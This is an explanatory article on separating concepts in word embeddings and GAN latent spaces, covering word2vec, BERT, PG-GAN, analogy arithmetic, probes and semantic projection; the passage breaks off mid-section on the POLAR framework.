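# Separating concepts in word embeddings (word2vec, BERT) and in image GANs (PG-GAN)

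## What word2vec, BERT and PG-GAN store, and what separating concepts means

A word embedding is a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, that represents a word. Neural networks learn these vectors from large collections of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, and similar vectors give similar pictures. Both kinds of vector encode many concepts that a person would recognize. A simple calculation on the vector for "queen" shows that the word is feminine, and a suitable change to a GAN's input adds eyeglasses to the face it generates. But a single number in a vector rarely corresponds to one concept, such as gender or royalty. Separating concepts, or disentangling them, means finding or building coordinates in which a person can read or change each concept on its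 own.

*Differentiable Disentanglement Filter* (Barzdins and Sidorovics, 2019) lists word2vec and BERT, which embed words, and PG-GAN, which generates images such as faces, as networks whose core concepts are hard to disentangle. (The paper mistakenly calls PG-GAN a recognition network, though PG-GAN does not classify images.) For all three, researchers usually guess first that a concept corresponds to a direction, a unit vector along which the concept varies, and they look for it with the same projections, linear classifiers and changes of coordinates.

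### The three systems

Word2vec came out of Google in 2013. It gives a static embedding: one vector per word, whatever sentence the word appears in. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe its skip-gram model, which learns vectors that are good at predicting the words nearby. Every word *w* gets two vectors, a word vector $v_w$ for when it stands at the centre and a context vector $v'_w$ for when it appears as someone else's neighbour. A direct estimate of the probability of each neighbour would require a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can run from a hundred thousand to ten million words. Negative sampling replaces that sum with a handful of yes-or-no questions. For a centre word *w* and a real neighbour *c*, training maximises

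$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{n_i \sim P}\left[\log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_w)\right]$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The left-hand term pushes up the dot product of "drank" with "milk" when the two stand together in the text. The sum pushes down the dot product of "drank" with *k* words that the program draws at random from a noise distribution *P*, in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words serve for a small corpus and 2 to 5 for a large one. Their test models had 300 numbers per word, a vocabulary of 692,000 words and a billion words of news to learn from. After training, the dot products track how much more often two words meet than chance would give, and users normally keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

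BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, called a contextual embedding, so "bank" has a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The model splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. Each layer then updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 120 vectors across the layers of the smaller model, and anyone looking for a concept in BERT must also decide which layer to look in.

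BERT learns by filling in blanks in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask marker, and adjusts the network to predict the originals. Of the picked tokens, 10% stay unchanged and another 10% are replaced with random ones, because mask markers don't appear when people later use the model. BERT also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Neither task uses labels for grammar or word senses.

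PG-GAN is an image generator from NVIDIA, introduced by Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The discriminator's output is used to improve the generator, and the discriminator is discarded after training. The generator's input, called its latent code, is a list of 512 random numbers. The first layer turns the code into a 4 × 4 grid with 512 features in each cell. Later layers double the resolution eight times to produce an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each, more than three million values in total. The name refers to the training schedule, in which both networks start with 4 × 4 images and gain new layers for each higher resolution. The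 new layers are faded in over 800,000 images, and the networks then stabilise over another 800,000. The face model was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, without labels for age, gender or eyeglasses.

A word2vec vector summarises which words appear near a given word in existing text, whereas a PG-GAN latent code is random noise that the generator turns into an image. PG-GAN has no built-in way to recover a code from a photograph.

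*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduces StyleGAN, PG-GAN's successor, which passes the random code *z* through an eight-layer network to get a second code *w*, also of 512 numbers. The image network never receives *z*. It starts from a fixed learned block, and *w* sets the scale and offset of every feature after each convolution. Unlike *z*, *w* doesn't have to follow a distribution that the designers fix in advance, which lets training reshape the space of *w* so that concepts lie along straighter lines.

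### Why single coordinates are arbitrary

The word2vec objective contains the vectors only in dot products of a context vector with a word vector. Take any invertible matrix *A*, multiply every word vector by *A*, and multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of *A*. Then

$$(A^{-\top} v'_c)^{\top} (A v_w) = v_c'^{\top} A^{-1} A v_w = v_c'^{\top} v_w$$

and every dot product is what it was. The objective has the same value, the predictions are identical, and all the coordinates have changed. Nothing in the training data favours one version over the other.

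Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, work out what follows. People compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, and that survives only if *A* is a rotation, a reflection or a uniform rescaling. The other choices of *A* make up a family of *d*(*d*+1)/2 − 1 dimensions, which is 45,149 for 300-number vectors, and every one of them alters the similarity scores without touching the objective. Some of the apparent superiority of one embedding over another may therefore be an accident of which solution the training run happened to land on. (The training procedure may narrow the field, since gradient descent does not treat a stretched solution like an unstretched one. Rotated solutions it treats alike.)

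Extra constraints can reduce or remove this freedom. Carrington and colleagues show that requiring the word-vector matrix *V* to satisfy $VV^\top = I$ leaves only rotations and reflections. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) gets a unique solution for a 300-dimensional model by fixing 300 of the context vectors in advance. This makes two runs comparable, but it doesn't make the axes meaningful, because the fixed vectors were chosen without regard to meaning.

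PG-GAN has the same kind of freedom, but less of it. Most work on the latent space assumes that the code *z* comes from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every coordinate. The density then depends only on the length of *z*. A rotation *Q* preserves length, so the rotated codes *Qz* have the same distribution as the original codes. Karras and colleagues scale each code to lie on a sphere, and rotation leaves the distribution on the sphere unchanged too. A second generator could undo the rotation and then do what the original did, with different weights only in its first layer. Over many random codes, it would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so the discriminator, which receives only images, could not distinguish the two generators.

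Rotating BERT's vectors is not an exact symmetry, because some steps in its layers rescale each coordinate separately. But its training objective does not reward a coordinate for matching a concept either.

To see the effect of this freedom, suppose word vectors had only two numbers and the data contained two concepts, gender (+1 for female) and age (+1 for adult). Suppose we then rotate the plane by 45 degrees.

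| Word | Gender | Age | First coordinate after the turn | Second coordinate after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| girl | +1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| man | −1 | +1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| boy | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

All distances and angles between the words are as before, but the new first coordinate puts "girl" at the top, "man" at the bottom, and "woman" level with "boy". This coordinate mixes gender and age, since it is femaleness minus adulthood. Raising it by 1 raises gender by 0.71 and lowers age by 0.71. If the two numbers were the input of a face generator, raising it would make every face more feminine and younger at once. No information is lost, because the sum of the two new coordinates, divided by 1.41, gives back gender exactly, and the second minus the first, divided by 1.41, gives back age. But recovering them requires knowing how to combine the coordinates.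 With hundreds of coordinates, the mixing can also be uneven. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) found that information about a category of words may sit in a few dimensions or spread over many.

### Three obstacles

Arbitrary axes are the mildest difficulty in separating concepts. If they were the only one, a suitable linear change of coordinates would be enough. One can look for a concept's direction using labelled examples, but without labels one needs an extra criterion to choose among the infinitely many sets of axes that fit the data equally well.

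Correlation in the training data is a worse problem. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found that PG-GAN's directions for gender, age and eyeglasses point partly the same way. They attribute this in part to CelebA-HQ, where older men are more likely than others to wear glasses. The StyleGAN paper gives a geometrical reason why a rotation cannot always separate concepts. If a training set has no long-haired men, every code must still produce a face that is plausible given that data, so no region of codes can stand for long hair on a man. But the codes fill a round cloud with no gaps, so the lines along which hair length and masculinity vary have to curve to close the hole. Karras and colleagues conclude that, with typical data, the concepts in *z* cannot be fully separated. If glasses and age go together in the world, separating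 them also means asking for combinations that the data hardly contain.

A space of *d* dimensions also has room for at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and 300 is a small number compared with everything that distinguishes 692,000 words. Barzdins and Sidorovics point to a way around this limit, which is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The typical cosine between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.06 in 300 dimensions, so a space can hold far more than *d* directions if small overlaps are tolerable. These overlaps add up, however. If we sum 30 random unit vectors in 300 dimensions and try to read off one of them with a dot product, the other 29 together contribute an error of about 0.3 against a signal of 1. The scheme therefore works when few concepts are active at a time and degrades as more become active. A network could in principle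 pack its concepts like this, but whether trained networks do is an empirical question. If they do, no change to another set of *d* axes can give every concept its own axis.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Karras and colleagues note that definitions of disentanglement vary, but that a common goal is linear subspaces that each control one factor of variation. To test whether a separation has worked, researchers either try to read a concept from the vectors or intervene, which means moving a vector and seeing what changes.

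The standard way to test whether a property can be read from a model's representations is to use a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as a classifier that learns to predict the property from those representations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Given vectors *x* with labels, such as faces with and without glasses, one fits a vector *r* and a number *b* so that $r \cdot x + b$ is positive for one group and negative for the other, then measures accuracy on vectors not used in the fitting. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task by itself, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the vectors. Restricting the probe to a linear model is meant to reduce this risk.

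The other common test of interpretability, word intrusion, uses human judges instead of labels. Judges see five words in random order and pick the odd one out. The usual procedure, described in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), takes the four words with the highest values on one axis and adds an intruder that ranks in the bottom half on that axis but in the top tenth on another. A sample question from *SEMIE* (2021) is "hyundai", "crumbled", "spectra", "suzuki", "kia". Guessing gets one in five right, so if judges pick "crumbled" much more often than that, the axis probably has a meaning that people recognise. The test was first used to check topic models, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto evaluation of interpretability. Some versions don't use human judges. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings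 with ICA* (2023) compares the intruder's average distance from the top words with their distance from one another, and *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) asks a language model to pick the intruder.

An axis can pass the intrusion test even if it mixes two concepts. In a real vocabulary, the top words on the turned axis that measures femaleness minus adulthood might be "girl", "schoolgirl", "niece" and "daughter", and anybody could spot "gearbox" among them. The axis would pass because the words at its extreme end are coherent, even though the axis as a whole is not.

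An intervention on PG-GAN replaces the code *z* with $z + \alpha n$, where *n* is a direction and α a step size, and runs the generator again. Barzdins and Sidorovics intervened similarly on a network that draws simple 3D rooms. They shifted each of its 256 internal units by up to 0.3 in either direction and found that a single unit could alter size, colour, shadows and wall texture together. In BERT, one can change a vector at one layer and run the remaining layers. Word2vec is harder to test this way because nothing comes after the vector, so one has to check which words are now nearest to it or what another program does with it.

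A direction that passes the reading test can still fail the intervention test, as the small example shows. Doubling the first of the turned coordinates in the table, which the word2vec objective permits, puts the words at (0, 1.41), (2.83, 0), (−2.83, 0) and (0, −1.41). A linear support vector machine, a common kind of probe, then separates female from male without error, and its direction is proportional to (1, 2). Moving "boy" along that direction until the probe classifies it as fully female puts it a little past the midpoint between "girl" and "woman", because each unit of gender along the probe's direction adds 0.6 units of age. The direction that changes gender alone is (2, 1), the line from "man" to "woman". The same direction works for both reading and changing a concept only when the concept's own direction is perpendicular to those of the other concepts.

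Conversely, the direction that works for intervention, (2, 1), does not measure gender correctly. When the four words are scored by their component along it, "girl" scores four times as feminine as "woman".

Shen and colleagues found this problem in PG-GAN. Their linear probe for eyeglasses was right on 95.6% of a test set of clear cases, but moving a code along the probe's direction changed the face's age and gender as well as adding glasses. The probe's accuracy was 80.1% on a random sample of all codes, and even that may overstate how well it detects glasses. Faces with glasses are rare in PG-GAN's output, so always predicting "no glasses" might be just as accurate.

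A probe can also detect information that the network holds but never uses, and then moving the vector changes nothing. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) extends this warning to using a probe's direction to delete a concept. The intrusion test does not involve the model's behaviour. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) distinguishes whether an explanation is useful to people from whether it accurately reflects the model, and recommends checking both. People can easily understand an axis whose top words are all car makers, but the network may still not treat it as a unit.

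## Why concepts show up as directions

The idea that a concept is a direction became popular through one piece of arithmetic. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and landed very close to the vector for "queen". Moving the terms around gives

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}} \approx v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}$$

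The four words form a parallelogram, so the offset from "man" to "woman" is the same as the offset from "king" to "queen". If "uncle" and "aunt" and all other such pairs also share this offset, it gives a direction for gender. Offsets also answered almost 40% of the paper's questions about grammatical forms. The vectors were the input weights of a neural language model that was not trained to solve analogies. The same arithmetic works with word2vec's vectors, and most attempts to explain it focus on word2vec because its objective is simple enough to analyse.

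### What the dot products measure

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products would satisfy word2vec's objective best. Take one word *w* and one context word *c*, and collect every term of the objective that contains both. Let #(*w*,*c*) be the number of times *c* appears near *w* in the text, #(*w*) and #(*c*) the number of word-context pairs that contain each of them, |*D*| the total number of pairs, and *k*, as before, the number of random words per real neighbour. If the program draws these in proportion to their frequency, *c* comes up as a random neighbour of *w* about $k\,\#(w)\#(c)/|D|$ times. Writing *x* for the dot product $v'_c \cdot v_w$, the terms add up to

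$$\ell(x) = \#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The derivative is zero when $\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)$ equals $k\,\#(w)\#(c)\,\sigma(x)/|D|$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, the best value is

$$x = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a corpus has a million pairs, with "drank" as the word in 1,000 of them and "milk" as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, the two would be paired twice. If they are actually paired 40 times, their PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. With *k* = 5, the program also draws "milk" as a random neighbour of "drank" about ten times, so the best dot product is log 20 − log 5 = log 4, or about 1.4. The sigmoid of 1.4 is 0.8, which is the share of real pairs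 when 40 are real and 10 are random.

The derivation treats every dot product as free to take its own value, and this requires far more dimensions than anyone uses. When Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and *k* = 5, the objective was 39% away from its optimum with 100 dimensions and still 7% away with 1,000. Pairs that never meet are another difficulty, because their PMI is minus infinity. (Word2vec's power of 3/4 matters less, since it only changes the frequency of *c* in the formula.)

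The result does show what an offset consists of. If we subtract the formula for "queen" from the formula for "king", log *k* and the frequency of the context word drop out:

$$v'_c \cdot (v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}}) = \log\frac{P(c \mid \text{king})}{P(c \mid \text{queen})}$$

Here *P*(*c* | king) is the share of neighbours of "king" that are *c*. The two offsets match if *P*(*c* | king) / *P*(*c* | queen) equals *P*(*c* | man) / *P*(*c* | woman) for every context word *c*. For example, if "beard" is five times as common near "king" as near "queen", it must also be five times as common near "man" as near "woman". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives a theorem of this kind for embeddings without reconstruction error, in which every dot product equals its target value, and argues that some noise does no harm. This leaves open why the ratios should match in ordinary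 text and why a few hundred dimensions are enough.

### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) answers both questions with a model of text. The model represents each word as a list of *d* binary attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not, adjective or noun. Each attribute influences the word's neighbours independently of the others, so the ratio of two words' actual co-occurrence to that expected by chance is a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest version, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the factor for attribute *k* is $1+s_k$ if the two words agree on it and $1-s_k$ if they differ, where $s_k$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute.

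Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender has strength 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they appear together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as they would by chance.

| | near "king" | near "queen" | near "man" | near "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
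| king − queen | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| man − woman | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| log king − log queen | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| log man − log woman | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

With the raw ratios as vectors, the two offsets differ, and king − man + woman ends up slightly nearer to "king" than to "queen". Taking logarithms makes the offsets identical, because the logarithm turns the product of two factors into a sum of two terms. "King" and "queen" have the same royalty term, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves log(1.2/0.8) = 0.41 beside male words and −0.41 beside female words, and subtracting "woman" from "man" gives the same values.

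Another way to see the difference is to write *r* and *g* for a word's royalty and gender, each +1 or −1, and *r*′ and *g*′ for its neighbour's. The raw ratio is then

$$(1+0.6\,rr')(1+0.2\,gg') = 1 + 0.6\,rr' + 0.2\,gg' + 0.12\,(rg)(r'g')$$

while its logarithm is −0.24 + 0.69 *rr*′ + 0.20 *gg*′. Each term is a pattern that assigns one number to every word. In the language of linear algebra these patterns are eigenvectors of the table, and their eigenvalues are in proportion to the coefficients. An embedding with *K* dimensions keeps the *K* strongest patterns. The patterns for royalty and gender give matching offsets. The product pattern *rg*, which puts "king" and "woman" on one side and "queen" and "man" on the other, spoils them.

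Korchinski and colleagues use this model to explain several observations about real embeddings. First, the top eigenvectors of co-occurrence tables already separate aspects of meaning. In the model, single attributes rank above their products when the strengths are small, because multiplying two small numbers gives a smaller one. Second, analogies get better as an embedding gains dimensions and then level off. In the model, they level off once the embedding includes all the attributes. Third, logarithms work better than raw ratios. The logarithm of the table has at most *d* + 1 patterns, however many words there are, so a short vector can hold them all. The raw table also has product patterns, and when the attributes vary widely in strength, some products rank above single attributes and make the analogies worse as dimensions are added. On Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary, the logarithmic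 version scored better on the standard analogy questions.

The fourth observation is the most surprising. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found that the analogy survives even after removing from the training text all the word pairs that exemplify it, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a table of 65,536 cells, and removing these pairs changes only one cell in each row, so "king" keeps its masculine pattern of co-occurrence with the rest of the vocabulary. Korchinski and colleagues ran the same test on Wikipedia's co-occurrence table. For one relation at a time, they set the cells for its pairs to zero, and analogy scores hardly fell. Deleting sentences that mention men and women together would therefore not remove a gender direction.

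The model is highly idealised, with no hierarchy among attributes and no words with several meanings, such as "bank". It also assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, but this matters little. Analogies still came out very well with twelve attributes, only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, and added noise. The assumption that all attributes are independent matters more, because without it the logarithm does not split into separate terms. In real text, independence may hold for some relations and fail for others.

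### The order in which training finds features

Levy and Goldberg's formula gives the target of training but doesn't determine which approximation word2vec learns with 200-number vectors. The best least-squares approximation of the PMI table is a poor match for word2vec. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors from this approximation scored 8.4% on the standard analogy questions, compared with 68.0% for word2vec trained on the same two billion tokens of Wikipedia.

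Karkada and colleagues replace word2vec's loss with a simpler one that closely approximates it while the vectors are short. With suitable weights on the word pairs, the target for two words that occur together *r* times as often as chance becomes 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 1.5 this is 0.40, close to the logarithm of *r*, which is 0.41. For words that never occur together, the target is −2 rather than minus infinity, so rare pairs can't dominate the fit. Factorising the new table of targets directly scored 66.3%, nearly as good as word2vec, and took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

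The simpler loss also has an exact solution for the whole course of training. The vectors start close to zero and grow along one eigenvector of the table after another. Each eigenvector, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, takes a time of about

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2}$$

where $s_0$ is the initial size of the embedding along it. Features with large eigenvalues therefore come first, and training stops adding them when it runs out of dimensions. On Wikipedia the first feature gathers personal names, the second words about government and the third words about geography. The hundredth has no recognisable theme.

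The derivation assumes the simplified loss, weights that make every pair count equally, vectors that start very small, and training in infinitely small steps on the whole corpus. Unlike word2vec, it also uses the same vector for a word as centre and as neighbour. Karkada and colleagues compared the result with ordinary word2vec, which learned similar features in a similar order, though its features mix somewhat as they grow.

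These features are mostly topics, which makes them less useful for separating concepts. The offset for a relation such as "went" and "going" combines a few strong features, several of them related to history or change over time, with small contributions from many others. Training favors certain axes, but these don't necessarily include gender or tense.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give a similar explanation for models that predict the next word from all the preceding words. Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context, and each entry depends only on whether the word ever follows the context. The model learns the table's strongest patterns fastest. In a toy corpus about organisms, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the second strongest separates mammals from other animals. They warn that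 a single pattern often has no meaning for people, and they look for categories in combinations of positive and negative signs across several patterns. Their theory assumes that the network can produce any vector for each context and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words.

### Circles and imperfect directions

Yes-or-no attributes give parallelograms, but months and years take many values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two months appear together in text, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Shifting every month forward by one then leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, so its eigenvectors are waves, in pairs of a sine and a cosine. The strongest pair goes through one cycle per year, so the twelve months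 form a circle in the plane of these two patterns. In that plane, the step from January to February points the opposite way from the step from July to August, so no single offset represents "the month after", even though the relation is completely regular.

Historical years, which do not wrap around, lie along a rippled curve. A linear probe can read the year from this curve, and each additional wave makes the reading more precise. But a straight step along the probe's direction leaves the curve, so changing the year is harder than reading it. The circles and curves appear both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. At moderate embedding sizes, the months still form a circle even when no sentence in the training text mentions two months. The proof assumes enough dimensions to reproduce the table fully. Whether the symmetry holds is an empirical question,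 and the paper's measurements of months and years fit it well.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, ask how parallel two offsets become during training. Their network learns from examples with two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. They compare the offset between squares and circles among red examples with the same offset among blue ones, and measure the cosine between the two. A cosine of 1 means that shape has one direction regardless of colour. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the cosine at the end of training is

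$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ is the strength of the shape-times-colour pattern in the inputs divided by the strength of the shape pattern, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio in the outputs that the network has to produce. If both ratios are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. If either is zero, it is 1.

The product pattern distorted the raw ratios for "king" and "queen". In that example its strength was 0.12 and gender's was 0.2, a ratio of 0.6. In an embedding that reproduces the raw table, the cosine between the two gender offsets is therefore (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 0.25. Taking logarithms removes the product pattern and raises the cosine to 1.

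Yang and colleagues obtain their exact solution by assuming that the output layer is always the best one for the current features, and that the data treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. But in a convolutional network that they trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, the cosine between the two offsets rose and fell before levelling off well below the ideal value of 1. When the offsets diverge, a shape probe trained only on red examples makes more mistakes on blue ones.

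### Arithmetic on faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2016) gave a similar early demonstration for image generators in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They introduced DCGAN, a predecessor of PG-GAN that makes small images from a code of 100 random numbers. They took codes for smiling women, subtracted codes for women with neutral faces, added codes for men with neutral faces, and got smiling men. The same method added glasses to women, using codes for men with and without glasses. Doing the arithmetic on pixels instead produced only blurred overlays.

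Radford and colleagues got unstable results when they used one code for each of the three ingredients, so they had to average the codes of three faces per ingredient. The code for one smiling woman also fixes her pose, hair, lighting and background, so subtracting another woman's code leaves all the differences between the two pictures, not just the smile. Averaging keeps the features that the faces share and reduces the rest. It probably also keeps the result within the range of codes that the generator can handle, because adding or subtracting three independent codes triples their random variance, and averaging three faces per ingredient divides it by three again.

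The derivations from co-occurrence don't apply to a GAN's random codes, and the evidence is also weaker. It consists of a few sets of pictures judged by eye, with no list of possible answers to score against. Later work on PG-GAN used many labelled codes per attribute instead of a handful of faces.

### What analogy scores measure

The standard analogy test for word embeddings is more generous than it looks. To answer "*a* is to *a*\* as *b* is to what?" (for example, "man is to woman as king is to what?"), it computes *a*\* − *a* + *b* and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Nearly all studies first exclude *a*, *a*\* and *b* from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them. The nearest word was then *b* itself ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and *a*\* in another 5%, so the intended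 answer came first in at most 2%.

The offset between related words is short, so adding it hardly moves *b*, and once *b* is excluded as an answer, the nearest remaining word may be the right one anyway. Linzen tested this by ignoring the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of *b*. This scored 70% on plurals, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still scored 45%. A high score on plurals therefore mostly means that "bananas" lies close to "banana". Over all relations, in the embedding that Linzen examined most closely, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour of *b* about 24%, so the offset accounts for only part of the method's score.

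How much the offset contributes varies with the relation. The full method's accuracy ranged from 13% to 90%, with high scores for capitals and comparatives ("bad" to "worse") and low scores for currencies and adverbs ("amazing" to "amazingly"). Superlatives are better evidence for a consistent offset than plurals, because the nearest neighbour of *b* is seldom the answer for superlatives. A consistent offset should also work in reverse, but accuracy was 69% from a US city to its state and only 17% from a state to its city. Many cities share one state, so their offsets can hardly all be equal. But accuracy on common capitals also fell in reverse, from 90% to 53%, although each country has one capital. Accuracy also depended on the context used in training. An embedding trained on the two words on either side did better on verb endings, and one trained on ten words did better on cities. The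 two-word version had the lowest overall score of the three that Linzen compared, but it gained the most from the offset.

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared offsets with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. They also found that the parallelogram fits some relations much better than others. They attribute part of the problem to geometry, because the distance between two offsets is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, while people's similarity judgements can violate both properties.

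Even a fairly scored analogy test can count an answer as correct when the offset is poor. In their 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues give the example of Japan + (Paris − France). As an embedding gains dimensions, the result may drift further from "Tokyo", but the other words move away too, so "Tokyo" is still the nearest word and the answer counts as correct. They therefore measured directly how consistent the offsets were. For each relation, they took the offsets of about 30 word pairs and compared the part the pairs share with the variation from pair to pair. The shared part stood out clearly, and relations in which it was stronger also had higher analogy scores. This is better evidence for concept directions than the famous example. Because offsets vary between pairs, a single pair such as "king" and "queen" gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction. Combining several pairs gives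 a better one, much as Radford and colleagues averaged several faces.

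## Naming and erasing a concept in word vectors

A direction computed from word pairs is named after the concept that separates each pair. For example, the difference between the vectors for "large" and "small" is meant to measure size. Researchers use such directions to rank words on a scale or to delete a concept, most often gender, by projecting it out of the vectors. Ranking only requires that the concept varies along the direction, but deletion also requires that the remaining coordinates contain no information about the concept, which is much harder to achieve.

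### Scales between opposites

Psychologists measure a word's connotations with the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people place the word between opposites such as "rivalry" and "friendship". Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, use word vectors to place words between opposites. For size, they subtract each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge" and average the nine differences. A word's size score is the dot product of its vector with this average. Dolphins and alligators should then have similar scores for size and very different scores for danger, which a single cosine between the two words cannot show.

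They tested the method on GloVe, a static embedding with 300 numbers per word, learned from 42 billion words of web text. For each of 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and size, 25 people rated the items on a slider. The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. Given two items from a category, the projections put them in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters largely agreed with one another, so noise in their ratings explains little of the mismatch between projections and ratings. The median correlation was lower for word2vec (0.33) and BERT (0.42).

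The medians hide large differences between combinations:

| Property | Correlation above 0.5 | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | first names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 | |
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60 | professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67 | US states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
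| Intelligence | first names 0.65, sports 0.61 | professions 0.47, cities 0.18, US states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Cost | | US states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

The same size line ranks animals fairly well but hardly ranks cities at all. For animals, wetness reached 0.79, but weight only 0.07. Large animals are mostly heavy, so the text evidently contains the information that the weight line misses. "Heavy" and "light" have several other senses, which may have made the weight line less accurate. Grand and colleagues suggest that a property is harder to recover if people describe it in varying words or seldom write about it.

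The scale needs words from both ends. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge" alone, or of the three words for small alone, the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "big" also reflects that it is a common, informal adjective. "Small" shares most of these other properties, so subtracting its vector largely removes them.

A single pair of opposites is an unreliable way to define a scale, because different pairs give quite different directions. The cosine between one of the nine differences and the average of the other eight was 0.53, averaged over all properties. Some of that similarity arises because each difference shares a word with four of the other eight. Even six mutually perpendicular word vectors would give 0.43.

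### A full set of named axes

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, replace all the coordinates of an embedding with named ones. They start from 1,468 pairs of antonyms and stack the differences between the two words of each pair as the rows of a matrix *D*. A word with vector *v* then gets a list *e* of 1,468 scores, one per pair, that satisfies

$$D^\top e = v$$

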